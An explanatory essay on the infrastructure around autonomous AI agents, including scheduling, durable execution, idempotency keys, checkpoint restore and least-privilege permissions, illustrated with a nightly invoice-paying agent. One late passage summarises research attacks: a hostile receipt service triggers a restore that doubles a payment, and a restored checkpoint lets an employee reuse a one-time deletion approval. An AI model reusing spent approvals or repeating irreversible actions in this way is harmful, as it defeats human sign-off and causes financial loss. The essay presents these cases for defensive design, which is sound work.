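# Infrastructure for autonomous AI agents: triggers, state, monitoring and permissions, and whether they matter more than the model

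## What surrounds the model in an autonomous agent

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading the results, without a person steering each step. The model only takes in and produces text, so ordinary software carries out the actions through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a payment. Willison (2025), who once collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, settled in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* on something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

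Many engineers who have tried to leave autonomous agents running unattended report that the model gave them less trouble than the surrounding software, which starts each run, saves its progress, and records and limits the agent's actions. Whether they are right depends largely on how their claim is interpreted.

### The loop and what it leaves out

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reduces to a few lines:

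```
context = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
loop:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + [reply, result]
```

The context is the text the model receives on each call. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the software runs it, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. A single task can take hundreds of tool calls, so the software also has to shorten the context before it exceeds the context window, the most text the model can handle at once.

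This loop works well on a laptop while its author watches, but nearly every line leaves out something an unattended job needs. Someone has to type the task in the first line. The context is a variable in the memory of one process, and if that process dies, the only record of what the agent has done is lost. The tool runs with whatever access the process has, which on a laptop is usually everything the owner can reach. The final reply goes to a screen that nobody may be watching. The loop also needs a machine that stays on.

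### Forty invoices at 02:00

Suppose a company sets up an agent that starts at 02:00 every night, reads 40 supplier invoices, matches each to a purchase order and pays those that match. A conventional program could handle the straightforward invoices. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) distinguishes an orchestrator, which always runs the same steps in the same order, from an agent, whose next step depends on the result of the last one. The invoice job needs an agent because some invoices will lack an order number, cover two orders, or bill for 98 boxes against an order for 100.

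Assume the model is good at all this. The job still needs:

- A trigger, the event that starts a run. Here it is a clock, plus a rule for the night when the previous run is still going at 02:00.
- Stored state outside the process. If the machine restarts after the agent has paid 23 invoices, something must still hold that fact. A common form is a session log, an append-only record of everything that happened in the run. Durable execution means running the program so that after a crash it resumes from recorded progress and does not start again.
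- Protection against paying twice. A payment is a side effect, a change the agent makes in the outside world, and restarting the program does not undo it. An idempotency key is a label that travels with the request, so that the bank carries out the instruction once even if it arrives several times.
- A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials. The invoices come from outsiders, and the agent may write code to read an odd file format. That code should run where it can't touch the rest of the company's systems.
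- Permissions that follow least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. This agent should read the invoices, read the orders and pay suppliers already on file, up to some limit. The sandbox does not make this redundant: as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out, a correctly isolated process can still do something destructive and unauthorized inside its own workspace.
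- Monitoring. A trace, the linked record of the run's model calls and tool calls with their inputs, outputs, times and costs, lets an accountant find out in the morning why invoice 17 went unpaid. There should also be an alarm for the night when nothing ran at all, since a run that never started leaves no trace.
- Deployment: a server that is up at 02:00, and a way to change the prompt or the model and go back if the matching gets worse.
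- A place for the invoices that don't match, and a person who looks there.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists similar components for agents in general: hosting, session management, a filesystem, isolation, credentials and observability (being able to reconstruct what the agent did). The list does not include triggers, which start a run.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five agent loops that the team runs to develop a commercial design product. The specification for each loop begins with the trigger, followed by the context that the loop must reload on every run, its authority, a verifier, a stop condition, and a rule for writing results back to a shared record. The team added the verifier after a deployment service accepted a request before the running system had changed, and began to require evidence from the running system. The invoice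 agent has the same problem with its bank, which can accept a payment instruction before the payment is completed.

### Pipeline, harness and infrastructure

The core pipeline does the task itself. It consists of the prompt that explains how to compare an invoice with an order, the model calls, and the sequence of steps. The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software directly around the model. It builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls, handles errors and determines when to stop. Agent infrastructure is everything outside the model and the core pipeline that a run depends on. It includes the harness's runtime code, triggers, stored state, sandboxes, monitoring, permissions and deployment.

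Published definitions draw these borders very differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. That definition includes the matching prompt, so gains from a better prompt count as gains from the harness. Gertler and colleagues also define the harness broadly, with sandboxing, permissions and monitoring among its eight components.

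de Macedo asks for four things: an adaptive loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, the harness leaves reasoning entirely to the model and does not second-guess its outputs. The two are hard to reconcile for the invoice agent, where a check that the payment equals the order total is second-guessing of a useful kind.

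Papers also use the word "infrastructure" differently, so two can both find that infrastructure matters while discussing different software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it for shared systems and protocols outside the agent, such as agent IDs and ways of reversing an agent's actions. It explicitly excludes memory systems and cloud computing, and most of the invoice list would not qualify. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) reserves the term "AI runtime infrastructure" for software that intervenes while the agent is running, which excludes systems that only keep traces.

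Agreeing on terms would not completely remove the difficulty, because developers now train models using particular harnesses. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that the harness is therefore part of the agent's effective behaviour rather than a neutral wrapper. If a model does badly in an unfamiliar harness, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the harness is the cause.

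### The claim and three ways to read it

Practitioners claim, in Anthropic's words, that "infrastructure is what separates a prototype from a production agent". Anthropic and several other companies that make this claim sell such infrastructure. Pang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experience as builders. When they moved to coding agents that could manage long tasks, they edited less code by hand, but a person still had to schedule the work. They write that the bottleneck had moved from generating code to an "outer loop" of state, authority, verification and release.

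Machine-learning engineers were making similar points well before language-model agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) described the maintenance costs of systems that learn from data. Their best-known figure shows the learning code as a small black box amid much larger boxes for everything around it. They warned that when a team relies on general-purpose packages, a mature system "might end up being (at most) 5% machine learning code", with the rest being glue code that moves data in and out of those packages. The 5% is not a measurement, though people are easily tempted to quote it as one.

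"Infrastructure matters more than the model" can mean at least three things:

1. Infrastructure takes most of the work and most of the code.
2. Infrastructure explains more of the difference in task success than the model does.
3. Infrastructure causes more of the failures.

Each of these statements could be true without the others. Suppose the invoice team spends three weeks on credentials and crash handling and two days on prompts. It then switches to a better model, and the agent goes from matching 29 invoices a night to 38, a bigger gain than any change to the harness brought. The only serious loss in the first year comes from a batch that the agent paid twice after a restart. For this team, the statements about work and failures are true, but the one about task success is not.

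The statement about work is the easiest to believe. The software company Red Hat, another vendor, tells developers that anyone deploying an agent with proper identity, tracing and governance ends up writing more integration code than agent code. But the amount of code is weak evidence of importance. A company that rents a language model may need only a few lines to call it, and a line count leaves out the weights that hold the model's abilities, so infrastructure will almost always look larger. Hours of work would be a better measure, because a ten-line permission rule can take a month to agree with the finance department, but data on hours is much harder to get than source code.

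For task success there is a precise version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write $B(M,H)$ for the benchmark score of model $M$ in harness $H$ and define two variances:

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_{H}[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_{M}[B(M,H)]$$

$HV$ is how much the score varies when the model stays fixed and the harness changes, and $MV$ is how much it varies when the harness stays fixed and the model changes. Their thesis is that $HV$ is often comparable to $MV$ or larger. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability. They say an experiment that varies both and finds the model's variance larger on average would refute it.

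Restricting the comparison to similar models strongly affects the result. Suppose one model matches 38 invoices in a good harness and 30 in a poor one, and a rival matches 36 and 27. Changing the harness moves the result by 8 or 9 invoices, while changing the model moves it by only 2 or 3. If the rival is instead a much older model that matches 12 and 9, changing the model moves the result by more than 20 invoices and changing the harness by at most 8. Including a sufficiently bad harness would increase the harness's effect relative to the model's. The ratio between the two effects therefore depends on which models and harnesses are compared.

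Such experiments also mostly test the harness. A researcher starts each benchmark run, and the agent normally spends no real money, so the results are poor evidence about triggers, bank credentials or deployment.

Vendors state the claim about failures most bluntly. *Can Today's AI Agents Survive Their Own Runtime?*, a post from the software company Kore.ai, asserts that the most common failure of agents in production "has nothing to do with the model". Cruz more carefully says that many of the most costly failures arise during execution. But this only describes when they happen, and Cruz's own examples include a model's reasoning drifting off task, which can happen even when the infrastructure works perfectly.

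Failures can be hard to count by cause even when the facts are clear. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which 11 of 30 iterations in one run failed consecutively because the evaluator could not process an enlarged batch within its 600-second limit. The failures continued until a person intervened. The paper attributes the root cause partly to the agent, which had no model of the limits it was working under, so the timeouts cannot be counted purely as infrastructure failures.

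*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), which studies agents that support decisions in manufacturing, attributes every failure it audited to "orchestration". But in each case the tools had returned correct values and the agent then mishandled them, for instance by attaching a value to the wrong production cycle. Many people would call that a model error. A better tool interface might have prevented it, but the researchers were still testing this.

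Other failures need two faults at once. Red Hat describes a billing agent that charged $4,000 to the wrong account. Its credentials gave it access to several billing accounts because that was the quickest way to get it running in development, and nobody restricted them before release. Presumably, something in the run also picked the wrong account. An investigator would probably blame the agent's choice if looking for the first mistake, but the permissions if looking for the missing safeguard. Anyone tallying causes has to choose one of these rules, and that choice can determine the result. The result also depends on whether they count failures or add up losses, since one double payment may cost more than a month of unmatched invoices.

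### Whether it will last

All three statements could be true of today's models but not of later ones. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* calls the harness transient because models take over abilities that once needed outside support. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do, which "can go stale as models improve". In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe developers training planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, but expect this to shift the boundary between model and harness rather than eliminate the harness. Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will manage their own harnesses. They cite Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose developers redesigned parts of the harness as models improved rather than removing them.

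Some of this disagreement probably arises because people have different items on the invoice list in mind. A procedure that reminds the model to compare totals makes up for a weakness in the model, and a better model may not need it. But even a model that never misread an invoice would still need the clock to start it at 02:00, the session log, and the bank credential to make payments. Better models may even need stricter isolation. Anthropic notes that giving an agent a credential with narrow powers relies on a guess about what the model can't do with it, and that this guess becomes less safe as the model becomes more capable.

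## How a run starts, and how it survives a crash

Cron, a Unix utility that launches commands at times listed in a text file, probably starts the invoice agent at 02:00. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, an account of how Google runs its scheduled jobs, describes ordinary cron launches as fire-and-forget, meaning that cron starts the command and doesn't track it. If the machine is off at 02:00, that night's run is lost.

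Companies that sell agents now also provide ways to schedule them. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a coding agent that takes the top bug off a list at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft for review. Before this feature, developers managed the cron jobs and servers themselves. OpenAI's *Automations* accepts cron syntax. Its standalone automations start a fresh run each time, so any information a run needs from an earlier one has to come from storage. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* keeps the schedule in a database, so it survives a restart of the agent.

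An event can also start a run. Anthropic lets users combine a schedule with calls from other programs and with events in a code repository, such as a new release. The invoice company could start a run whenever a supplier's email arrives. It would then probably want a queue, which holds each message until a worker program has processed and acknowledged it. If forty invoices arrived in the same minute, they would wait in the queue instead of starting forty agents at once.

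### Missed and overlapping runs

Products differ in what they do when a start time passes and nothing runs. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* marks the run as missed and never makes it up. Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* runs the task once if it is less than ten minutes late, and otherwise skips it and records how late it was. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* covers an agent on a desktop computer, which may be asleep at the start time. When the user reopens the app, the app makes up the latest missed run and discards older ones. Kubernetes' *CronJob*, the scheduler in a widely used system for running software on many machines, lets the developer set a deadline for late starts. If there is no deadline and a job has missed more than 100 start times, CronJob does not start the job and logs an error.

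The effect of a missed run depends partly on how the company words the invoice agent's task. If the agent is told to pay yesterday's invoices, each missed night leaves some unpaid, but if it is told to pay everything outstanding, the next run catches up and a skipped night only delays payment by a day. Davidovič writes that Google would rather skip a launch than risk launching twice, because a job's owner can usually repair a skipped launch, while nobody can recall a newsletter that has gone out twice. But a monthly payroll job shouldn't be skipped either, so owners need an independent way to notice a skipped launch.

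A schedule can fire without the agent running. In *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule*, varunt, a user of the coding tool Cursor, reported that an hourly agent stopped running on 20 March while the daily ones continued. Someone who had checked Cursor's backend confirmed that the runs had stopped even though the schedule was still firing correctly. Status labels can mislead too. In Redpanda's run history, "Succeeded" means that the agent accepted the run, which is little evidence that it paid any invoices.

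The opposite problem is a run that is still going when the next one is due. Kubernetes can let both run (the default), skip the new run, or replace the old run with the new one. Replacing would be a poor choice for the invoice agent because it could kill a run halfway through a payment. Skipping is safer, but one stuck run can then block every later run. These settings apply only to jobs from the same schedule, so if an employee starts the agent by hand at 01:55, they won't stop the 02:00 run from starting.

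Two runs can spoil each other's work even when neither repeats anything. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) defines a task's footprint as everything it reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something in the other's footprint. The researchers gave four coding tasks to teams of agents built on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and varied how strictly the scheduling software enforced the order of subtasks. One task was to remove an obsolete argument from the Django web framework. Running its subtasks in parallel, in the order the plan called for, took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but agents overwrote each other's changes or relied on code that another agent had removed. The researchers then fed the failed plan back to the planner, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was still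 1.23 times as fast as running the subtasks one by one.

Mraz and colleagues argue that a better model would not have prevented such conflicts, because each agent did its own part correctly, but their results are less clear-cut. Plans from Opus, the stronger model, led to fewer conflicts than plans from Haiku. On two tasks with thin problem descriptions, every planner produced a defective plan, and stricter ordering did not fix it.

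### Why one event can start two runs

Suppose a worker takes the message "invoice 23 has arrived" from a queue, and the queue never receives an acknowledgement. The worker may have crashed before doing anything, it may have finished the job and crashed just before acknowledging it, or the network may have lost the acknowledgement. The queue can't distinguish between these cases. It can deliver the message again and risk a duplicate (at-least-once delivery), or drop it and risk losing the invoice (at-most-once delivery).

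Cloud platforms commonly deliver the same message more than once. *Durable Functions* (Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, 2021), a formal study of Microsoft's system for long-running cloud programs, gives the example of a function that counts messages by reading a number, adding one and writing it back. A repeated delivery makes the count too high. The count can also end up too low, because two copies of the function running at once can both read 7 and both write 8.

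Scheduled triggers have the same weakness. Google Cloud warns that its scheduler can, in rare cases, run a job several times for one scheduled time. Kubernetes says that it starts a job "approximately once" per scheduled time, and that it may start two or none. Both tell developers to make their jobs idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. Burckhardt and colleagues observe that this is hard, and that application code often ends up slightly wrong, cluttered with checks for duplicates, or both.

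Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes an agent scheduler that starts each scheduled run at most once. It moves the next start time forward before it launches the agent, so a crash during the run can't trigger the same run again at every restart. As a result, a run is occasionally lost, and the scheduler logs the loss with a reason.

Duplicate starts are fairly easy to prevent if every start has an ID. Durable Functions lets the caller choose a run's ID and won't start a second run with the same one. If the trigger for 5 December always uses `invoices-2026-12-05`, a second delivery does nothing. Davidovič explains that the ID has to include the scheduled time. Google's scheduler might launch a short job and crash before updating its backups, and the job might finish before a backup takes over. Without the scheduled time in the ID, the backup can't match the completed job to a launch,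 so it launches the job again.

Names don't help when two differently named runs must not overlap, such as the nightly run and the employee's. Those runs can share a lock, which only one run can hold at a time. If the lock never expired and its holder crashed, neither run could start again, so engineers use leases, which are locks that expire unless the holder renews them. Suppose the invoice agent takes a ten-minute lease and then waits eleven minutes for a slow model call without renewing it. The lease expires and a second run starts. The first run then gets its reply and pays invoice 23, which the second run is also about to pay. Checking the lease just before each payment makes a double payment less likely but can't rule it out, because the process can stall between the check and the payment.

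Databases have a better defence. In the Durable Functions design, any number of workers may carry out the same piece of work, but the store accepts a worker's result only if the saved state hasn't changed since that worker began, so only one of them can save. This protects the company's own records, but both workers may already have sent instructions to the bank.

### Stop rules and spending limits

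In some runs, the model never stops calling tools. Mraz and colleagues mention hallucinations that trigger endless reasoning loops. The usual protection is a cap on steps, time or cost. Redpanda counts a run as failed if it takes more than 14 minutes, which would give a 200-step agent an average of only 4.2 seconds per step. The invoice agent should also have a cap on its total payments in one night.

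Agents that share a budget can overspend it if the software checks each call separately. Suppose 50,000 tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) remain in the night's budget, and an agent has two helper agents, each about to make a call that could use 40,000. If the software only compares each call with the remaining budget, both calls pass, though together they could use 80,000. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that reserves the most a call could use before it starts, then replaces that reservation with the actual usage afterwards. The second helper would have to wait or stop. Each charge also counts against the budgets of the agents above, so an agent gets no extra budget by splitting its work among helpers. If a crash leaves the actual usage unknown, the runtime charges the maximum. Zhang cautions that these counts are not the same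 as the provider's bill.

A limit should take effect between steps. Software that kills the agent as soon as the budget runs out may stop it after it has sent a payment but before the payment is recorded.

### The arithmetic of long runs

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and steps fail independently of each other, a run of $n$ steps finishes cleanly with probability $p^n$. Say the invoice agent takes five steps for each of its 40 invoices, and each step works 99.5% of the time:

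$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

So something goes wrong on almost two nights out of three. Now let the harness retry every failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability $0.005^2 = 0.000025$:

$$(1 - 0.005^2)^{200} \approx 0.995$$

A few lines of retry code have raised the share of clean runs from 37% to 99.5%. Without retries, a model upgrade that halved the failure rate would raise that share only to 61%.

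Retries work only on failures that something detects. Suppose that in 0.1% of steps the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order and every tool reports success. Nothing triggers a retry, and however often the harness repeats the other failures, the share of clean runs can't rise above about

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

The company can raise that ceiling only with a model that makes fewer such mistakes or a check that exposes them. A check that caught nine in ten would raise the ceiling to 98%. Whether the infrastructure or the model matters more to this agent depends a lot on how many of its failures are visible. Timeouts and crashes are easy to repair from outside the model. Catching a wrong match takes more work, because someone has to figure out what a right one looks like and write the check.

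The independence assumption is often false. If the bank's server is down, an immediate retry will fail too, and a model that misread an invoice may well misread it again from the same context. If half of all failed steps fail again on the retry, the failure rate per step is 0.25%, and 61% of runs finish cleanly instead of 99.5%. But when failures are clustered, the 37% estimate for runs without retries can be too low. At 0.5% per step, a 200-step run has one failure on average. If all of these failures come from outages that hit one run in ten and make ten steps fail in each, 90% of runs finish cleanly without retries.

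The formula also counts every error as final, but agents often recover from errors, for instance by correcting a bad file path after reading the error message. And it leaves out the harm that a seemingly successful step can do later. If the agent records the wrong supplier early in the run and doesn't notice, every later step will use the wrong supplier. I would trust these figures more for comparing remedies than for predicting how a particular agent will do.

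Retrying a single step also requires the results of the earlier steps to still exist. If a failure instead sends the agent back to the beginning, the expected number of steps before it gets through $n$ in a row is

$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}$$

If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a 200-step run takes an average of about 345 step attempts when the harness restarts from the beginning after each failure, compared with 201 when it retries only the failed step. For a 1,000-step run, the averages are about 30,000 and 1,005. The invoice agent has a more pressing reason not to start again, because it has already paid some of the invoices and could pay them twice.

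### Recording and replaying a run

The obvious way to resume a program is to save its entire memory and load it again after a crash. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues point out that mainstream programming languages do not support this. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal and Durable Functions save the results of the steps instead. Burckhardt, Kallas and colleagues (2021), in *Serverless Workflows with Durable Functions and Netherite*, show what such a history looks like for a two-step program. For the invoice agent, part of it might read:

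```
RunStarted      invoices-2026-12-05
StepScheduled   ask model: what should happen to invoice 23?
StepCompleted   pay $1,840 to supplier 117
StepScheduled   pay $1,840 to supplier 117
StepCompleted   bank accepted the payment
StepScheduled   ask model: what next?
--- crash ---
```

After the crash, a new process runs the program from its first line. When the program reaches the question about invoice 23, the engine finds the answer in the log and returns it without calling the model. When the program reaches the payment, the engine returns "bank accepted the payment" from the log without sending the payment again. The program's variables get the same values as before. The log has no result for "what next?", so the engine makes that call and the run continues from there.

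Replay works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order. Suppose the code processes foreign suppliers first if the time is before 02:30. The original run started at 02:10 and took that branch. A replay at 02:40 takes the other branch and requests a step for invoice 31, where the log has the result for invoice 23. At best the engine detects the mismatch and stops. Code that controls the order of steps must therefore be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Durable Functions requires anything unpredictable, such as a random number or a network request, to go into a separate step (an "activity") whose result the engine records. Changing the program while a run is unfinished can break replay in the same way.

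In Durable Functions, an agent can follow this rule even though its model's text generation does not repeat exactly. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues require determinism only of the code that orders the activities, and explicitly not of the activities themselves, so a model call can be an activity. The loop around it does little more than append text to the context and pass it on, so with recorded replies and tool results it rebuilds exactly the context the agent had before the crash. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) states that durable engines forbid non-deterministic activities, and that this limits their use for agents. That claim is too strict, at least for Durable Functions.

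The engine has to record the model's reply because it may not get the same one again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* that even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, small rounding differences in the graphics chips can change the output. Mraz and colleagues therefore recommend logging every model output and tool response. The same applies to summaries that a model writes to shorten the context. If the process stops before saving a reply, the reasoning in it is lost and the engine has to ask the model again.

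Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues proved that this kind of recovery works. They defined an ideal system that never fails and a realistic one in which workers can crash and several may attempt the same work, then showed that the ideal system could have done anything the realistic one visibly does. A further proof shows that replaying a history is equivalent to saving the program's state directly, provided the code is deterministic. But *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) stresses that the result depends on a strong assumption, that all the state that matters is in one store, which the engine can update in a single all-or-nothing step. The realistic model leaves out calls to external services, because a retry can repeat them and the repetition is visible outside the system. So the theorem covers the agent's progress through its list of invoices but not the payments.

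Very long logs make replay slow. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at one point, which lets recovery start there and replay only later entries. Davidovič gives the example of replacing a thousand log entries that each add 1 to a counter with a single entry that sets it to 1,000. Netherite, the engine in the paper by Burckhardt, Kallas and colleagues, combines a log with periodic checkpoints. For an agent with a few hundred steps, the time saved is probably small, since replay makes no model calls. Checkpoints are more useful for agents that run for weeks or write files in a sandbox. Replaying a log of results does not restore those files, so the checkpoint needs to include a copy of the disk.

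### Paid, but not recorded

The crash in the log above was lucky in its timing. If the process had died slightly earlier, after the bank accepted the payment but before the engine recorded it, the last line would be `StepScheduled pay $1,840 to supplier 117`. The log would look the same if the process had died before sending the request.

On replay, the engine finds no result for the payment and, by default, sends it again. Recording the payment before sending it doesn't solve the problem, because after a crash in between, the company's books show the invoice as paid although the supplier never received the money. Vendors who promise that each step completes "exactly once" normally mean that the engine records one completion, even though the step itself may have run twice.

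An idempotency key closes the gap if the bank supports it:

1. The harness creates a key for the payment, such as `supplier117-invoice23`, and writes it to the log.
2. It sends the payment with the key. The bank pays and stores the key together with its reply.
3. The process crashes before recording the reply.
4. The restarted run finds the unfinished payment in the log and sends it again with the same key.
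5. The bank recognises the key, moves no money and returns its original reply, which the harness now records.

The key has to identify the payment, not the attempt. A new random key for each attempt gives no protection against paying twice. A key that contains the date of the run is nearly as bad, because tomorrow's run may find invoice 23 still marked unpaid and pay it again under a new key. A bank may also delete old keys after a while, so retrying a payment a month after a crash may pay the invoice twice even if the key is the same.

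Keys also require the agent to make the same decision after a restart, which is another reason to log the model's output. Burckhardt, Kallas and colleagues note that idempotence doesn't hide a crash when the second attempt does something different, because the effects of both attempts remain. If the restarted model decides that invoice 23 covers two orders and makes two payments of $920, each payment has its own key, so the bank has no reason to refuse either.

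Many services do not support keys. According to Davidovič, recovering from a half-finished operation requires that it be safe to repeat or that there be a way to check whether it happened. The harness could put "invoice 23" in the payment's reference field and, after a crash, search the account's recent transactions for it before trying again. This works only if the list is up to date. If a bank accepts an instruction at 02:14 but doesn't list it until 06:00, a search at 02:15 will not find the payment. Mraz and colleagues want services to confirm when an effect has become lasting and visible.

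If neither condition holds, no amount of logging on the company's side will reveal what happened. Zhang's Agent libOS is designed around this limit. Before any outside call, it saves its intention to make the call and reserves the permission and budget for it. It then sends the request, and afterwards classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. After a crash it sorts unfinished calls into three cases:

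| What the records show | What may have happened | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| No saved intention | The request never left | Nothing to repair |
| A saved intention, and certainty that sending had not begun | The request never left | Cancels the intention and releases the reservations |
| A saved intention, and sending may have begun | The bank may or may not have paid | Marks the outcome unknown and does not resend |

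A missing reply or a timeout never counts as proof that nothing happened. Only a receipt or similar record from the service can settle an unknown outcome, and only if the developer has installed code to fetch it. Zhang does not claim that each action happens exactly once. As a cautious default, an unknown outcome also stops the task from continuing automatically. At the invoice company, 17 other invoices would wait until somebody had looked at number 23. Under a less strict rule, the agent could set that invoice aside and continue with the rest. For a reminder email, it may be better to risk sending it twice.

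### Compensation

Sometimes the agent discovers a problem after the action has taken effect. It may have paid twice, or paid correctly and then learned from a later step that the goods were never delivered. The bank can't delete a completed payment, so the agent can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as requesting a refund.

In the saga pattern, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, the developer pairs each step with its compensation in advance. If a later step fails permanently, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, the invoice agent might close the purchase order, pay the supplier and then fail to register the goods in the warehouse system because they don't exist. The software would then request a refund and, after that, reopen the order.

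Compensation rarely restores the original situation. The supplier may be slow to refund or may refuse, and people will still remember the original email after a correction. A compensation can also crash halfway, so it needs its own log entry and key, or the company may receive two refunds and owe one back. Agent libOS records whether an effect is reversible but does not compensate for it. Zhang writes that a future version would have to treat compensation as a new operation with its own permission. That seems right, since an agent allowed to pay suppliers should not automatically be allowed to reclaim money from them.

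Mraz and colleagues would prefer services that make compensation less necessary. In the try-confirm-cancel pattern, the service holds an action as tentative until the caller confirms it, much as a hotel reserves an amount on a card before charging it. Because agents can run for hours, a hold that expires too soon cancels legitimate work, but one that lasts too long ties up money for runs that crashed.

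### Restoring an old checkpoint

Many agent tools let a person rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, and some restore one automatically after an error. Restoring a checkpoint discards everything after it, whereas replay uses the whole log up to the crash, including the record of every payment. If the company restores the invoice agent to the point after invoice 20, the agent's context will contain no record of payments 21 to 23, so the agent will pay those suppliers again.

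Fault-tolerance researchers call this the output commit problem. Software can roll back its own state, but not messages it has already sent. The traditional solutions are to save enough state before each message that the program never has to roll back past it, or to make any repeated message identical to the first so that the receiver can ignore it. Zheng and colleagues argue that language models undermine the second solution, because a restored agent writes its request again and the new version may differ from the first.

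In *ACRFence*'s example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob, using a reference number it generated. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank treats the payment as new, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. The paper tested this with the open model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Because the checkpoint was placed just before the transfer, these trials show that a restore can cause duplicate payments but don't measure how often it happens in practice. *ACRFence* tests only one model, whereas *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines how duplicates depend on the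 model, the harness and the design of the tool.

A harness that derived the key from the invoice number would have stopped this attack. But Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. Users of all 12 had reported related problems, including repeated emails, repeated charges and tools that ran again after a person approved them. These reports come from bug trackers and forums, and not all involve checkpoints, so they are weak evidence of how often these problems occur.

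A restore can also bring back permissions that have already been used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, lets the agent use it, and then restores the agent to the moment before it did. The agent has the approval again, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

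Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, logs irreversible actions outside the state that a checkpoint restores. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with that log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly declares that the agent is on a new branch. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be fooled by one written to mislead it. Agent libOS also keeps the record of outside effects separate from the restored state, but does so with ordinary code. Restoring a checkpoint leaves that record in place, and a copy of an agent started from an old checkpoint does not regain permissions that someone has since revoked.

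## Permissions, identity and isolation

Logs and idempotency keys keep the invoice agent from paying a supplier twice, but its access determines whether it can pay someone it shouldn't pay at all. The quickest way to give it access is to let it log in as the accounts manager who used to do the job. The agent can then do everything the manager can, including adding suppliers, changing their bank details and reading salary records. The bank's records show the manager's name beside every payment, so nobody can tell which ones the agent made. If something goes wrong, the company can cut the agent off only by locking out the manager too.

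Giving an agent its own identity lets the company give it narrower access, trace its actions and revoke its access separately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, also proposes linking each agent to a specific user so that somebody remains accountable for it. Unattended agents often run with a user's own credentials instead. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that a scheduled routine in Anthropic's coding agent runs with every credential the user has connected.

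### A proper subset of the user's permissions

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, a design for controlling what company agents can read and do, puts the rule formally. If $P_u$ is the set of operations a user may perform and $P_a$ is the set for an agent acting for that user, then

$$P_a \subset P_u$$

The inclusion is strict, so there is always at least one thing the user can do and the agent can't. For operations they share, the agent needs at least as much approval as the user. For the invoice agent, the company might choose:

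| Operation | Accounts manager | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a supplier already on file | Up to $50,000 | Up to $5,000, or more with approval |
| Add a supplier | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | With a colleague's approval | No |
| Read salary records | Yes | No |

The ban on changing bank details matters most, because fraudsters often send an invoice and claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank. Anyone who can both change an account number and send a payment can steal money without help, so accounts departments have long split these powers between people. The nightly cap is needed as well as the limit on each payment, since 40 payments of $5,000 come to $200,000.

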